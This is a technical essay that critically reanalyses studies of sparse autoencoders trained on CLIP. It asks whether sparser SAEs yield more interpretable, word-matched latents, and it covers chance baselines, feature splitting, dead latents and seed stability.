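From k = 256 to k = 64, the number of strong matches grows about fivefold while the share that survives falls to a third, so the number of surviving matches rises. From k = 64 to k = 32, the number of strong matches grows by only 17% and the share that survives falls by more than 17%, so the number of surviving matches drops.

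The position of the peak therefore depends on the cut-offs. Lowering the ratio from 2 to 1.5 would let more of the strong matches through, and the sparsest SAEs could gain the most because they lose the most matches to the ratio test. The peak might then move to k = 32 or disappear. A ratio above 2 could move it towards k = 128. This is a guess, because Zaigrajew and colleagues publish counts for only one pair of cut-offs, but anyone with the similarity scores could easily check it.

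### Inside each design

The ReLU SAEs fit the claim best. Their counts rise with the penalty at every width: 8, 29 and 97 at rate 8; 2, 19 and 31 at rate 16; and 0, 7 and 16 at rate 32. The share that passes the ratio test stays between 10% and 13% at rate 8, so the count there follows the number of strong matches. But three SAEs per width are weak evidence for a trend, and the jump from λ = 0.003 to λ = 0.03 is large. Zaigrajew and colleagues also trained a ReLU SAE with λ = 0.01, which has a zero fraction of 0.762 at rate 8 and would fill the gap, but they did not include it in the table of concept counts.

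The TopK counts peak at k = 64 at all three widths. At rate 8, the drop from 238 to 216 could easily be luck. If the counts varied between training runs as much as counts of independent random events do, the difference between two counts of this size would have a standard deviation of about 21. The drops of 35 at each of the other widths are harder to attribute to luck, and the peak is more believable because it falls at the same k each time. But the three widths share the same images, vocabulary and cut-offs, so they aren't independent replications.

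Even so, if the simplest form of the claim were true, k = 32 would yield more valid concepts than k = 64, and nothing in the TopK results suggests that it does. The results fit better with a count that rises as the code gets sparser, up to a point. One reason for a decline could be that very sparse SAEs learn latents that combine several concepts.

The two Matryoshka SAEs differ only in how the loss weights the reconstructions, so they are the best-controlled comparison in the table. Reverse weighting gives a sparser SAE at every width. It also gives more valid concepts, but not by much: 140 against 125 at rate 8, 132 against 128 at rate 16 and 121 against 98 at rate 32. At rate 8, the two zero fractions differ by 0.081. The zero fractions of the TopK SAEs span only 0.060, yet their counts differ by up to 104. A given change in the zero fraction therefore doesn't have a fixed effect on the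 count.

### The "3–8 times" figure

At rate 8, the claim that TopK SAEs have 3 to 8 times as many valid concepts as ReLU SAEs is about right for only one of the three ReLU SAEs, the one with λ = 0.003. It has 29 valid concepts, and the four TopK SAEs have 4.6 to 8.2 times as many. The claim is wrong for the other two, since the TopK SAEs have 1.4 to 2.5 times as many valid concepts as the ReLU SAE with λ = 0.03 and 17 to 30 times as many as the one with λ = 0.001.

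Averaging the counts doesn't bring the ratio within the range at the larger widths. The mean TopK count is 4.5 times the mean ReLU count at rate 8, but 11 times at rate 16 and 26 times at rate 32. The ratio grows almost entirely because the mean ReLU count falls from 45 to 17 to 8, while the mean TopK count stays between 195 and 200.

The smallest of these ratios matters most for the argument about sparsity, because it involves the only ReLU SAE that is about as sparse as the TopK ones. When sparsity is nearly equal, the TopK advantage at rate 8 shrinks from as much as thirtyfold to about twofold. This seems to be good evidence that sparsity explains most of the gap between the designs, but the same comparison at the larger widths is evidence against that explanation.

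The appendix also places the Matryoshka SAEs between the other two designs, which is true on average. But Matryoshka RW has more valid concepts than the sparser TopK SAE with k = 256 at rates 8 and 16. It also has more than the ReLU SAE with λ = 0.03 at all three widths (140 against 97, 132 against 31 and 121 against 16), although the ReLU SAE is sparser at each width.

### Same sparsity, different design

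At rate 32, the ReLU SAE with λ = 0.03 and the TopK SAE with k = 128 both have a zero fraction of 0.964, or about 885 active latents per image. They also reconstruct CLIP's vectors about equally well, leaving 12% and 11% of the variance unexplained, but the ReLU SAE has 16 valid concepts and the TopK SAE has 231.

Sparsity and reconstruction give no reason to prefer either of these two SAEs, yet their counts of valid concepts differ by a factor of 14. It's hard to see how sparsity could replace the count, let alone human inspection.

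The ReLU SAE has more strong matches than the TopK SAE (1,304 against 745), but nearly all of them fail the ratio test. If the ratio test compares latents, as the published counts suggest, the ReLU SAE probably has several latents close to the same word. It may split concepts into finer ones or contain near-duplicates. Neither would necessarily make an individual latent hard to understand, so the 14-fold gap may reflect redundancy more than a difference in how many latents a person would find meaningful.

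The designs also differ in learning rate, not only in loss function. Zaigrajew and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each design, which is a sensible way to give each its best chance. They chose 0.00005 for ReLU, 0.0001 for Matryoshka and 0.0005 for TopK, so the TopK rate was ten times the ReLU rate. They searched for these settings on another CLIP model and then on ViT-L/14 at expansion rate 8, and reused the results for the wider SAEs. A learning rate that suits a ReLU SAE of width 6,144 may not suit one of width 24,576, which might partly explain why the ReLU counts collapse.

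TopK training also leaves some latents dead, meaning that they are never among the k largest for any training image. At rate 32, 14,535 of the 24,576 latents in the TopK SAE with k = 32 are dead, while the ReLU SAEs have no dead latents at any width. Quadrupling the width of this TopK SAE only about doubles the number of live latents, from 4,909 to 10,041. Fewer live latents mean fewer close rivals for each word, which should make the ratio test easier to pass. This may help explain why the TopK counts hold steady as the SAEs get wider and the ReLU counts don't.

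### Changing the width

Across widths, the zero fraction and the number of active latents can rank SAEs in opposite orders, as the ReLU SAE with λ = 0.03 shows:

| Width | Zero fraction | Active latents | Strong matches | Concept count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,144 | 0.920 | 492 | 874 | 97 |
| 12,288 | 0.945 | 676 | 1,046 | 31 |
| 24,576 | 0.964 | 885 | 1,304 | 16 |

As the SAE widens, it loses valid concepts, while its zero fraction and its number of active latents both rise. If we measure sparsity by the zero fraction, the SAE becomes sparser, so the correlation between sparsity and valid concepts is −1. The same measurements give a correlation of +1, as the claim predicts, if we use the number of active latents instead, because the SAE then becomes denser.

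Neither sign is evidence about sparsity here, because λ is the same in all three rows. The rows differ in width, and also in length of training, since the SAEs at rate 32 trained for 20 epochs instead of 30. As the SAE widens, the number of strong matches rises and the ratio test removes more of them. Width affects the zero fraction, the number of active latents and the difficulty of the ratio test.

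Pooling all 27 SAEs hides this problem. The number of valid concepts then has a correlation of 0.71 with the zero fraction and −0.77 with the number of active latents, so the claim appears to hold under both measures of sparsity. This is because the differences between designs outweigh the effect of width. But the pooled correlations would be a poor guide to choosing a width, because the two measures would lead to opposite choices.

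### Measuring sparsity on captions

Sparsity also depends on the inputs. The zero fractions so far all come from images, but Zaigrajew and colleagues also ran the same SAEs on the text vectors of CC3M captions. The TopK SAE with k = 64 and width 6,144 has a zero fraction of 0.950 on images and 0.715 on captions, so its number of active latents rises nearly sixfold, to about 1,750. The zero fraction of the ReLU SAE with λ = 0.03 barely changes, from 0.920 to 0.901, which makes it the sparsest of the nine on captions.

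With the caption figures, the correlation between zero fraction and concept count falls from 0.87 to 0.18 at rate 8. It falls to 0.13 at rate 16 and 0.23 at rate 32. The concept counts are unchanged.

A good argument for preferring the image figures is that the SAEs trained on images, and several of the TopK ones reconstruct captions very badly. With k = 32 at rate 8, the error is larger than if the SAE ignored the caption and always output the average caption vector. An SAE that reconstructs captions this badly isn't using its latents the way it learned to in training, so we can learn little about what they represent from how many are active.

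However, the concept count matches latents to text vectors, and one attraction of CLIP is that a single set of latents might serve for both pictures and words. Anyone who wants to use an SAE for both can't treat its sparsity on images as a fixed property. At a minimum, the claim needs to specify that sparsity is measured on the kind of data used in training.

### The limit in training and the sparsity afterwards

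Lifting the TopK limit after training increases the number of active latents by a much larger factor in some SAEs than in others. At rate 8, the SAE with k = 32 ends up with about 246 active latents per image, nearly eight times its training limit, while the one with k = 256 has 614, or 2.4 times its limit. SAEs with a larger k still have more active latents at this rate, but this order doesn't hold at rate 32, where the SAE with k = 32 has about 1,524, the most of the four TopK SAEs.

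The dead latents may explain this, since they can become active again without the limit. At rate 32, all but 64 of the latents in the SAE with k = 32 are active for at least one ImageNet image, including more than 14,000 that were dead in training. The latents that were dead received little or no training, so there's no reason to expect them to be selective. The zero fraction of this SAE may therefore partly measure how often untrained latents are positive.

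The problem is more obvious in a variant called BatchTopK, which applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs. It allows an average of k active latents per input, so a crowded picture can have more of them than a blank one. Zaigrajew and colleagues added this design after reviewers asked for it but didn't count its concepts. At rate 8 the results after lifting the limit are:

| BatchTopK limit k | Dead latents in training | Zero fraction | Active latents |
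|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4,278 | 0.698 | 1,856 |
| 32 | 3,080 | 0.776 | 1,376 |
| 64 | 1,477 | 0.877 | 756 |
| 128 | 539 | 0.898 | 627 |
| 256 | 919 | 0.882 | 725 |

The SAE with the strictest limit during training is the densest afterwards. The five SAEs rank in the same order by number of active latents as by number of dead latents, which fits the explanation that the dead latents become active again.

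If the pressure to use few latents in training drives the concept count, k should predict the count better than the zero fraction does, but among the TopK SAEs it doesn't. The correlation between a smaller k and a higher count is 0.8 at rate 8 and 0.4 at the other two widths, while the correlation between the zero fraction and the count is 0.8 at all three. With only four SAEs per width, and a doubtful zero fraction among them, this difference could easily be due to chance.

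### A controlled test

A controlled experiment that varies only k or λ would need more settings than the published table has, particularly below k = 32 and around the peak at k = 64. Fixing the learning rate would keep the comparison simple, but the best rate may depend on k, so a fixed rate could put some of the SAEs at a disadvantage. Trying a few learning rates at each setting and reporting all the counts would show whether this matters.

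The dead latents are harder to control, since a stricter limit tends to produce more of them. Zaigrajew and colleagues did not use the usual methods for reviving them. Researchers running a new test could use one of these methods, or compare SAEs with similar numbers of working latents. They should also report sparsity both with the limit in place and with it lifted, and publish the counts at several cut-offs so readers can see whether a peak stays in the same place.

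Separating the effect of sparsity from that of design would require comparing each TopK SAE with a ReLU SAE of the same width, with λ adjusted so that both have the same average number of active latents on the same images. If their counts of valid concepts still differed greatly, as they do at rate 32, something other than average sparsity would have to be the cause. Repeating this at several widths, with training length held constant, would show how much of the collapse in the ReLU counts is due to width.

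If Zaigrajew and colleagues still have the SAEs, some of the work wouldn't require any training. Counting valid concepts in the five BatchTopK SAEs would help decide between the two explanations, because the SAEs trained with stricter limits tend to be less sparse afterwards. If the count depends on the zero fraction, it should be highest at k = 128, and if it depends on the pressure in training, it should be highest at one of the stricter limits. The TopK SAE with k = 512 would also be useful. At rate 8 its zero fraction is 0.922, almost the same as for k = 128, so by that measure it should have around 200 valid concepts, whereas by its limit in training it should have fewer than the 134 found at k = 256. It reconstructs images badly, with 35% of the variance unexplained, so a low count could have more than one explanation, but a high count would be hard to reconcile with the idea that a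 strict limit makes latents specialise.

The CLIP model and vocabulary are just as easy to vary. Zaigrajew and colleagues trained the same designs on the smaller CLIP ViT-B/16 and published the zero fractions, but no concept counts. Anyone can use the score files that accompany *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders (MSAE) for CLIP* to recount the concepts with its different word list and other cut-offs.

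## How a concept count can be inflated

A concept count can rise without the SAE becoming any easier to understand. Latents may match words by chance, or several latents may share one concept. A wider SAE has more latents to match, some latents depend on the random initialization, and researchers may choose a vocabulary or cut-off after seeing the results. These problems could distort the comparison if they are worse in sparser SAEs, but an error that raised every count by the same proportion would not change how the SAEs rank.

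### Matches by chance

In the narrowest SAEs, each word has 6,144 latents it could match, so its best match can look good even if the latents point in random directions.

Let $t$ be a word's vector and $p$ a random direction, both of length 1, in $n$ dimensions. Rotating the space changes no angles, so we can place $t$ along the first axis, and the cosine is then the first entry of $p$. The squares of the $n$ entries add up to 1, so each averages $1/n$, and the cosine has mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt n$. For CLIP's 768 dimensions that is 0.036, and the distribution is nearly normal. The expected maximum of $m$ such cosines is at most $\sqrt{2\ln m}$ standard deviations:

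$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max\cos\big]\le\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{2\ln 6144}{768}}\approx 0.15.$$

The bound is slightly loose, and the true value is about 0.135. Increasing the width to 24,576 raises it only to 0.147, because it depends on the logarithm of $m$. Even the best of all 230 million word-latent pairs (37,445 words times 6,144 latents) should reach only about 0.21.

By this standard, the cut-off of 0.42 is very strict, at nearly 12 standard deviations. The ratio test is also strict, because the highest of 6,144 random cosines is typically only about 7% higher than the second highest.

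The similarities are much lower with the bias removed. The best match for each word clusters around 0.1, which is lower than random directions would achieve, and the maxima of 0.15 to 0.2 could also arise by chance. Subtracting a long bias shrinks good matches too, so these low values don't show that the latents are meaningless. But similarities this small aren't evidence for a latent's name without a better estimate of what chance would produce.

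The calculation's main assumption is also wrong, because typical best matches are below 0.135 and evenly spread directions would match better. CLIP's vectors don't fill their 768 dimensions evenly. If most of the variation is in fewer dimensions, random directions drawn from the same region are closer to one another. The next table repeats the calculation for vectors spread evenly over fewer dimensions.

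| Dimensions filled | Expected best match for one word | Expected pairs above 0.42 |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.13 | practically 0 |
| 200 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| 150 | 0.30 | 9 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 1,400 |

At 200 dimensions, chance still doesn't undermine the published counts, but at 100 it could produce more than a thousand pairs above the cut-off. Real vectors don't fill any number of dimensions evenly, so the table can't give CLIP's actual chance level, but it does show that knowing CLIP has 768 dimensions isn't enough to determine that level.

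Repeating the count on meaningless directions would show how much it is inflated. The control has to break the link between the latents and the words, which shuffling the order of the latents would not do. One option is to permute the 768 entries of every decoder direction in the same way. This preserves the angles between latents, including near-duplicates, but the directions no longer line up with the vocabulary. Another option is to draw random directions with the same covariance as CLIP's image vectors, which preserves the uneven spread but loses the near-duplicates. If either control gave 100 valid concepts, a count of 216 would be much less impressive.

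### Random baselines

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues applied this idea to the usual measures of SAE quality in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They trained ordinary SAEs on language models, mainly Google's Gemma-2-2B, along with three versions whose learning was restricted. The frozen-decoder version keeps the decoder's random initial directions throughout training. The frozen-encoder version keeps the encoder's random initial directions instead, so what activates each latent is largely random. The soft-frozen-decoder version lets the decoder learn, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

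To score interpretability, Korznikov and colleagues sampled 200 latents from each SAE. One language model described each latent from the texts that most activated it, and a second used the description to predict which of 100 new texts would activate the latent. The best baseline scored 0.87 and the fully trained SAEs 0.90. On sparse probing, which tests whether a single latent can identify a given concept, the baselines scored 0.69 and the trained SAEs 0.72. On causal editing, which tests whether changing latents changes one fact and leaves others alone, the scores were 0.73 and 0.72. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that a large dictionary alone can inflate probing scores, because some of its tens of thousands of latents will correlate with any concept by chance.

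Some of these results fall short of a match. Over three training runs, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Only about 30% of the latents with a frozen encoder scored above 0.7 for interpretability. The soft-frozen decoder can also learn word directions while staying close to its random start. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its start can consist of 0.8 times the starting direction plus 0.6 times a new one at right angles. If the new one is a word's vector, the latent has a similarity of 0.6 to that word and passes the 0.42 test.

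The fully frozen decoder is therefore a better test than the soft-frozen one of how high a concept count can get by chance. Its count may well be close to zero, in which case the concept count would pass a check that automated descriptions fail. The result for the frozen encoder is harder to predict, because its decoder can still learn and might acquire directions near words even though each latent responds to a more or less arbitrary set of images.

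Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and random SAEs on CLIP, but only by looking at the images that activate their latents. Some trained latents in layers 3 and 9 were clearer than random ones, while many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. The comparison used inner layers of a smaller CLIP model, so it provides little evidence about SAEs trained on CLIP's final vectors.

They also ran an experiment on synthetic data. They built each 100-dimensional vector from about 20 of 3,200 known directions, and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents. When all the directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but BatchTopK recovered only three while explaining about 67% of the variance. When some directions were much rarer than others, as concepts in real data are, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs recovered 7% to 9%. All the SAEs had the same target number of active latents, so sparsity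 can't explain why TopK recovered more directions than the others.

In the published CLIP counts, chance matches are unlikely to raise the sparser SAEs' counts more than the others' if all the decoders spread over CLIP's space in a similar way. SAEs of the same width then have the same chance level, and an equal number of false matches in each doesn't change their ranking by concept count. If the decoder directions of some SAEs crowd into fewer dimensions, the chance levels may differ, and only a baseline made separately for each SAE would reveal that.

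### One concept in several latents

Anthropic researchers found in 2023 that a latent in a narrow SAE often corresponds to several more specific latents in a wider one. They called this feature splitting. For example, a latent for base64, a way of encoding data as text, split into one for letters in base64, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. A count of latents with sensible names would rise from one to three.

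Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, separated splitting from real additions by inserting latents from a GPT-2 SAE of width 1,536 into one of width 768. A latent with new information should improve the reconstruction, while one that repeats existing information should make it worse. Latents tended to improve it if their highest cosine similarity to any decoder direction in the narrower SAE was below about 0.7, and to worsen it if the similarity was higher. By that cut-off, 657 of the 1,536 latents were new, including one for the phrase "make sure". The other 879 overlapped with the 768 already in the narrower SAE. If every latent had a clear name, doubling the width would double the concept count, but fewer than half the latents in the wider SAE would represent anything new.

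Splitting can make a code sparser as well as adding latents. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE has six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and represents a blue square with two of them. A larger SAE can have nine latents, one for each combination, and represents the blue square with one. Till (2024) made a similar argument earlier about the L1 penalty, in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*. If two features often occur together, a latent for the pair means one fewer active latent each time they do, but an SAE of limited width may then have no latent left for a rarer feature.

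The example of colours and shapes also shows how much the concept count depends on the counting rules. If the six words have vectors at right angles to each other and each combined latent points halfway between its two words, its cosine similarity to each of them is 0.71.

| What is counted | Six separate latents | Nine combined latents |
|---|---|---|
| Latents with a match above 0.42 | 6 | 9 |
| Distinct words with a match above 0.42 | 6 | 6 |
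| Matches that also pass the ratio test | 6 | 0 |

Nothing in the second SAE passes the ratio test on either reading, because each latent has two equally good words and each word has three equally good latents. The one-to-one rule also prevents one word from counting many times. Splitting is therefore more likely to lower the published counts than to raise them, and the collapse of the wide ReLU SAEs may be an example.

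These rules can still miss repetition when related latents match different words. In the Matryoshka SAE that contains the "smile" latent, the valid concepts include both "nighttime" and "light", which Zaigrajew and colleagues describe as lights in darkness. The two latents may be worth distinguishing, but they surely respond to many of the same photographs. A vocabulary full of synonyms and foreign words makes it more likely that split latents will match different words.

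The training method seems to affect how much SAEs split concepts in CLIP. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) replaced the encoder with an optimisation that finds the best sparse code for each input separately. With their method, a latent for golden retrievers in a narrow dictionary had six related latents in a dictionary four times as wide, for things like fur, tails, muzzle shapes and puppies. ReLU and TopK SAEs had nearly the same retriever latent at both widths, with cosine similarities of 0.99 and 0.98. These are single examples, but Choi and colleagues found the same tendency across four models.

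They also found that an early version of their method produced 5,564 duplicated latents in a 12,288-latent dictionary for CLIP. Adding a penalty on similar latents that activate together reduced the number of duplicates to about one.

To check for repetition, researchers can group the valid latents whose decoder directions are close and count the groups. At a similarity threshold of 0.7, the value from GPT-2, near-copies merge, but related latents can remain separate. In the dictionary of Choi and colleagues, one ReLU latent for beer bottles had five relatives, including latents for bottle necks and bubbles, and their directions had similarities of only about 0.5 to one another. Whether these latents should be grouped depends on what counts as a concept. Researchers could publish the number of groups at several thresholds and let readers decide.

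### Raw counts and shares

A wider SAE has more latents, so it can have more matches even if each latent is no more likely to be meaningful. In the published table, the clearest example is the ReLU SAE with λ = 0.001. As its width grows from 6,144 to 24,576, the number of latents that are the best match for some word rises from 4,116 to 11,417, but the number of those also above 0.42 falls from 77 to 32. Counting only best matches would make the wider SAE look nearly three times as good.

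The full tests remove this growth, and for most of the SAEs the raw count is flat or falling. But a flat count means something different for 6,144 latents than for 24,576. The TopK SAE with k = 32 shows how much the denominator matters, assuming that each valid concept corresponds to one latent:

| TopK, k = 32 | Width 6,144 | Width 12,288 | Width 24,576 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept count | 216 | 197 | 203 |
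| Dead latents in training | 1,235 | 4,727 | 14,535 |
| Share of all latents | 3.5% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Share of live latents | 4.4% | 2.6% | 2.0% |

The concept count falls by 6% from the narrowest SAE to the widest. As a share of live latents, it falls by more than half, and as a share of all latents, by more than three quarters. The count shows how many concepts an SAE offers for a search tool, while a share gives the odds that a latent picked at random has a distinctive name.

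Dead latents make the choice between the two shares important. They probably contribute few matches but still enlarge the total, so an SAE with thousands of them looks worse as a share of all latents and better as a share of live ones. This changes the comparison among the TopK SAEs, whose raw counts peak at k = 64:

| Share of live latents | Width 6,144 | Width 12,288 | Width 24,576 |
|---|---|---|---|
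| k = 32 | 4.4% | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| k = 64 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| k = 128 | 3.5% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| k = 256 | 2.3% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

The peak disappears, and at every width, SAEs trained with a stricter limit have a larger share of live latents with a valid name. Across all nine SAEs at the smallest width, the rank correlation with the zero fraction rises from 0.87 to 0.90.

This supports the claim that sparsity makes latents specialise, but it doesn't settle whether live latents are the better denominator. Training with k = 32 may kill latents that would have been hard to name, which would raise the share among live latents by removing the worst ones. The number of live latents also changes when researchers lift the TopK limit and dead latents become active again. The SAE's users would then encounter those latents, so the share of all latents would better reflect what they see.

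A good report would give all three figures, the definition of "dead", and the number of valid concepts that come from dead latents. The last number isn't in the published tables. If that number were large, the shares in the second table would be too high, mostly for the SAEs with the strictest limits.

### Latents that depend on the random start

Some of the concepts in a count may depend more on the training run than on CLIP, if a second run with a different random seed would produce different latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested how common this is in language models. They trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They then paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximise the average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder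 direction and by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both.

In Pythia-160M, 42% of 32,768 latents were shared between training runs, compared with 30% of 131,000 latents in the much larger Llama 3 8B. About 35% of the latents in a Pythia SAE had no counterpart in any of eight other SAEs. Pooling the concepts from several runs would therefore increase the count with each run.

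A latent with a good description won't necessarily reappear in an SAE trained from a different seed. Paulo and Belrose found that latents shared across more seeds had better descriptions on average, but some latents that appeared in only one SAE also had high-scoring descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1, although its similarity to the latent it was paired with in the other SAE was only 0.10.

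Zaigrajew and colleagues measured stability in the same way for 16 SAEs on CLIP, all at expansion rate 8, and report that it is highly correlated with sparsity. The highest decoder score is 0.688, for TopK with k = 64, and the lowest is 0.200, for ReLU with λ = 0.001, which isn't far above the 0.135 expected of random directions. The rank correlation between stability and the zero fraction is 0.77. It rises to 0.95 without one SAE, TopK with k = 512, which has a zero fraction of 0.922 but a stability of only 0.248.

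Unstable latents are a poor explanation for the higher concept counts in sparser SAEs. Across the nine SAEs with published counts, the count has a rank correlation of 0.92 with stability, slightly higher than its correlation with sparsity. Counting only reproducible concepts would probably lower the counts of dense SAEs more than those of sparse ones, widening the gap.

The results from language models only partly agree with those from CLIP. Paulo and Belrose also found less overlap when k was larger, so sparser TopK SAEs were more stable. But their ReLU SAEs were more stable than TopK SAEs of the same sparsity, whereas on CLIP the TopK SAE with k = 128 scores higher (0.625) than the nearly equally sparse ReLU SAE with λ = 0.03 (0.522). Which design is more reproducible evidently depends on the model or the training details.

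Duplicates can inflate stability scores as well as concept counts, because a latent with many copies is more likely to have a close match in another run. A version of Choi and colleagues' method with 5,564 duplicates had a consistency score of 0.85 across seeds. The score fell to 0.78 in the final version, after they removed almost all the duplicates.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 that differed only in their seed. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a latent with a similarity of at least 0.7. Most latents reappeared either in nearly every SAE (stable) or in almost none (unstable). Removing unstable latents harmed reconstruction less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many. Unstable latents were also more likely to respond to surface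 patterns, such as fragments of words. The descriptions of 4.5 times as many stable latents as unstable ones received a perfect score.

However, the unstable latents together covered much the same region of the model's space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues infer that the SAEs often divide the same region in different ways, much as two maps can divide a city into different districts. If so, the individual latents are arbitrary, but they aren't noise. This only partly defends a concept count, because the count treats each latent as a unit and these latents don't reproduce across runs.

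Concept names might reproduce across training runs better than latent directions do. If latents from two runs each have a similarity of 0.59 to "smile" and have nothing else in common, their similarity to each other is only 0.59², or 0.35. They would fail the 0.7 test for a shared latent, yet both runs could count "smile" as a valid concept. A direct check would be to train each SAE with perhaps five seeds and report the average count, its spread, and the number of words that are valid in at least four of the five runs.

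### Choosing the rules after seeing the results

Five possible similarity cut-offs, three ratios, two vocabularies and two treatments of the bias give 60 ways to count the same latents. Researchers who try several and keep the one with the most sensible results can inflate the count unintentionally, since results may seem sensible partly because the researchers expected them.

Zaigrajew and colleagues set their cut-off after seeing which matches looked right, but there is no sign that they tuned it to favour sparse SAEs. Still, readers can't tell how many other reasonable choices would have led to the same conclusion. One such choice, dropping the ratio test, changes the conclusion at the largest width, where it puts the ReLU SAE with λ = 0.03 ahead of the equally sparse TopK SAE.

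Applying a more lenient cut-off to all the SAEs raises every count, but it preserves the order of the SAEs only if the similarities have a similar distribution in each one. Suppose one SAE has 300 latents that score around 0.45 and another has 200 that score around 0.55. Cut-offs of 0.42 and 0.5 are both fair, but the first SAE has more valid concepts at 0.42 and the second has more at 0.5.

To prevent this, researchers can choose the rules on one set of SAEs and count concepts in another. For example, they could set all the rules using CLIP ViT-L/14 and then test the claim once on the smaller ViT-B/16. They shouldn't just reuse the 0.42 cut-off, however. The smaller model's vectors have 512 entries, so at expansion rate 8 a word's best match among evenly spread random directions would be about 0.16 instead of 0.135. A rule such as "the lowest cut-off at which a shuffled decoder gives fewer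 than one match" would carry over better.

### Good latents without a word

A count can also be too low, because the tests reject clear latents that no single word in the vocabulary describes. Bottle necks and the muzzle shapes of retrievers are easy to recognise in pictures, but naming them takes a phrase. Concepts that CLIP represents only for images may be far from every text vector.

These omissions could easily outnumber the concepts that pass. The Matryoshka SAE with the "smile" latent has 140 valid concepts and 6,004 other latents. If 5% of the others are clear to a person, the count leaves out about 300 concepts, more than twice as many as it includes. If this rate differed by one percentage point between two SAEs of this width, the number of omitted concepts would differ by about 60. The TopK SAEs with k = 32 and k = 64 differ by only 22 valid concepts at the same width.

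Undercounting could distort the ranking of SAEs because it may affect some more than others. Wider SAEs tend to have more specific latents, which are less likely to have a one-word name. Very sparse SAEs may combine concepts, and the tests reject a latent for "blue square" even if it responds to nothing else. In both cases, the tests would miss concepts. Dense SAEs might have latents that are clear only when considered together with others, but that would be a failure of the latents themselves.

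Researchers could estimate how many valid concepts the count misses by taking a random sample of rejected latents from each SAE, having people or a language model describe them without knowing which SAE they came from, and testing the descriptions on new images. With 200 latents per SAE, if 10% of the rejected latents are in fact valid, the standard error is about two percentage points, or roughly 125 latents at a width of 6,144. That error is small enough to check whether the ReLU SAE with eight valid concepts really has so few, but far too large to rank the TopK SAEs with the highest counts.

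## Whether other measures of interpretability agree with sparsity

Several measures of interpretability don't match latents to a word list, so they can detect interpretable latents that a concept count misses. Some compare the images that activate a latent or check latents against human annotations. Others test how well a judge can predict when a latent is active, or whether changing latents changes a model's behaviour as intended. Researchers have applied most of these measures to SAEs at different levels of sparsity, and the results conflict.

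### Similarity of the images that activate a latent

The monosemanticity score of Pach and colleagues is high if the images that activate a latent look alike. They record the latent's value on a large set of images and rescale the values so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. This gives a weight $a_n$ for each image $x_n$. A separate image model, DINOv2, turns the image into a vector $E(x_n)$. The score is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of different images, weighted by how strongly both images activate the latent:

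$$\mathrm{MS}=\frac{\sum_{n\neq m}a_n a_m\cos\big(E(x_n),E(x_m)\big)}{\sum_{n\neq m}a_n a_m}.$$

(The printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. A latent active on 1% of the images could then score at most about 0.0001, but the reported scores go up to 1.)

Suppose a latent has a value of 1 on each of two photographs of parrots and 0.5 on a photograph of a ruler. The parrot photographs have a similarity of 0.8 to each other and 0 to the ruler photograph. The pair of parrots has a weight of 1, and each pair of a parrot and the ruler has a weight of 0.5, so the score is 0.8/2 = 0.4. If the latent's value on the ruler were 0.1, the score would be 0.67.

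To check the score against human judgement, Pach and colleagues showed people the 16 images that most activated each of two latents and asked which set's images were more similar and more focused on the same thing. Three people answered each of 1,000 questions. The majority answer matched the score 56% of the time when the two latents' scores differed by less than 0.1, and 81% of the time when they differed by 0.3 to 0.4. For differences above 0.8, agreement was 93.5% according to the paper's text and 100% according to its table. The score is therefore good at ranking latents whose scores differ clearly. But the user study only included SAEs with k = 20, so it didn't test whether the score is equally accurate at other sparsity levels.

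For the effect of sparsity, they trained four SAEs on CLIP's final image vectors, using the Matryoshka design with nested dictionaries:

| k | Variance explained | Mean score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.3% | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 60.6% | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 66.8% | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 74.9% | 0.07 | 0.69 |

The mean score falls every time k rises, as the claim about sparsity predicts. The caption gives the expansion rate as 16, but the row for k = 20 is identical to the paper's results at rate 1, so these SAEs probably had only 768 latents.

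Part of this relation is built into the score. With 768 latents and k = 50, the average latent is active on 6.5% of images, or about 3,300 of the 50,000 in ImageNet's validation set. That is as many images as 65 of the set's 1,000 categories contain. With k = 1, the average latent is active on about 60 images, roughly one category's worth, and images from one category look more alike than images from 65. A latent for grass, or for the colour red, could have a low score even though a person could easily understand it. The score therefore depends on how narrow a latent is as well as how clear it is, and when the number of latents is fixed, lowering k makes the average latent narrower.

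Pach and colleagues also compare SAE latents with CLIP's own units, which have a mean score of 0.01. An SAE of the same width reaches 0.16, so the increase doesn't require extra latents. But the rescaling puts CLIP's units at a disadvantage. Their values can be positive or negative, and the rescaling sets only the most negative one to 0, so a typical image has a weight well above 0. The score is then close to the average similarity of all pairs of images, even if the unit's highest values all come from parrots. This would explain why the scores of CLIP's units are almost identical, with a standard deviation of 0.0002.

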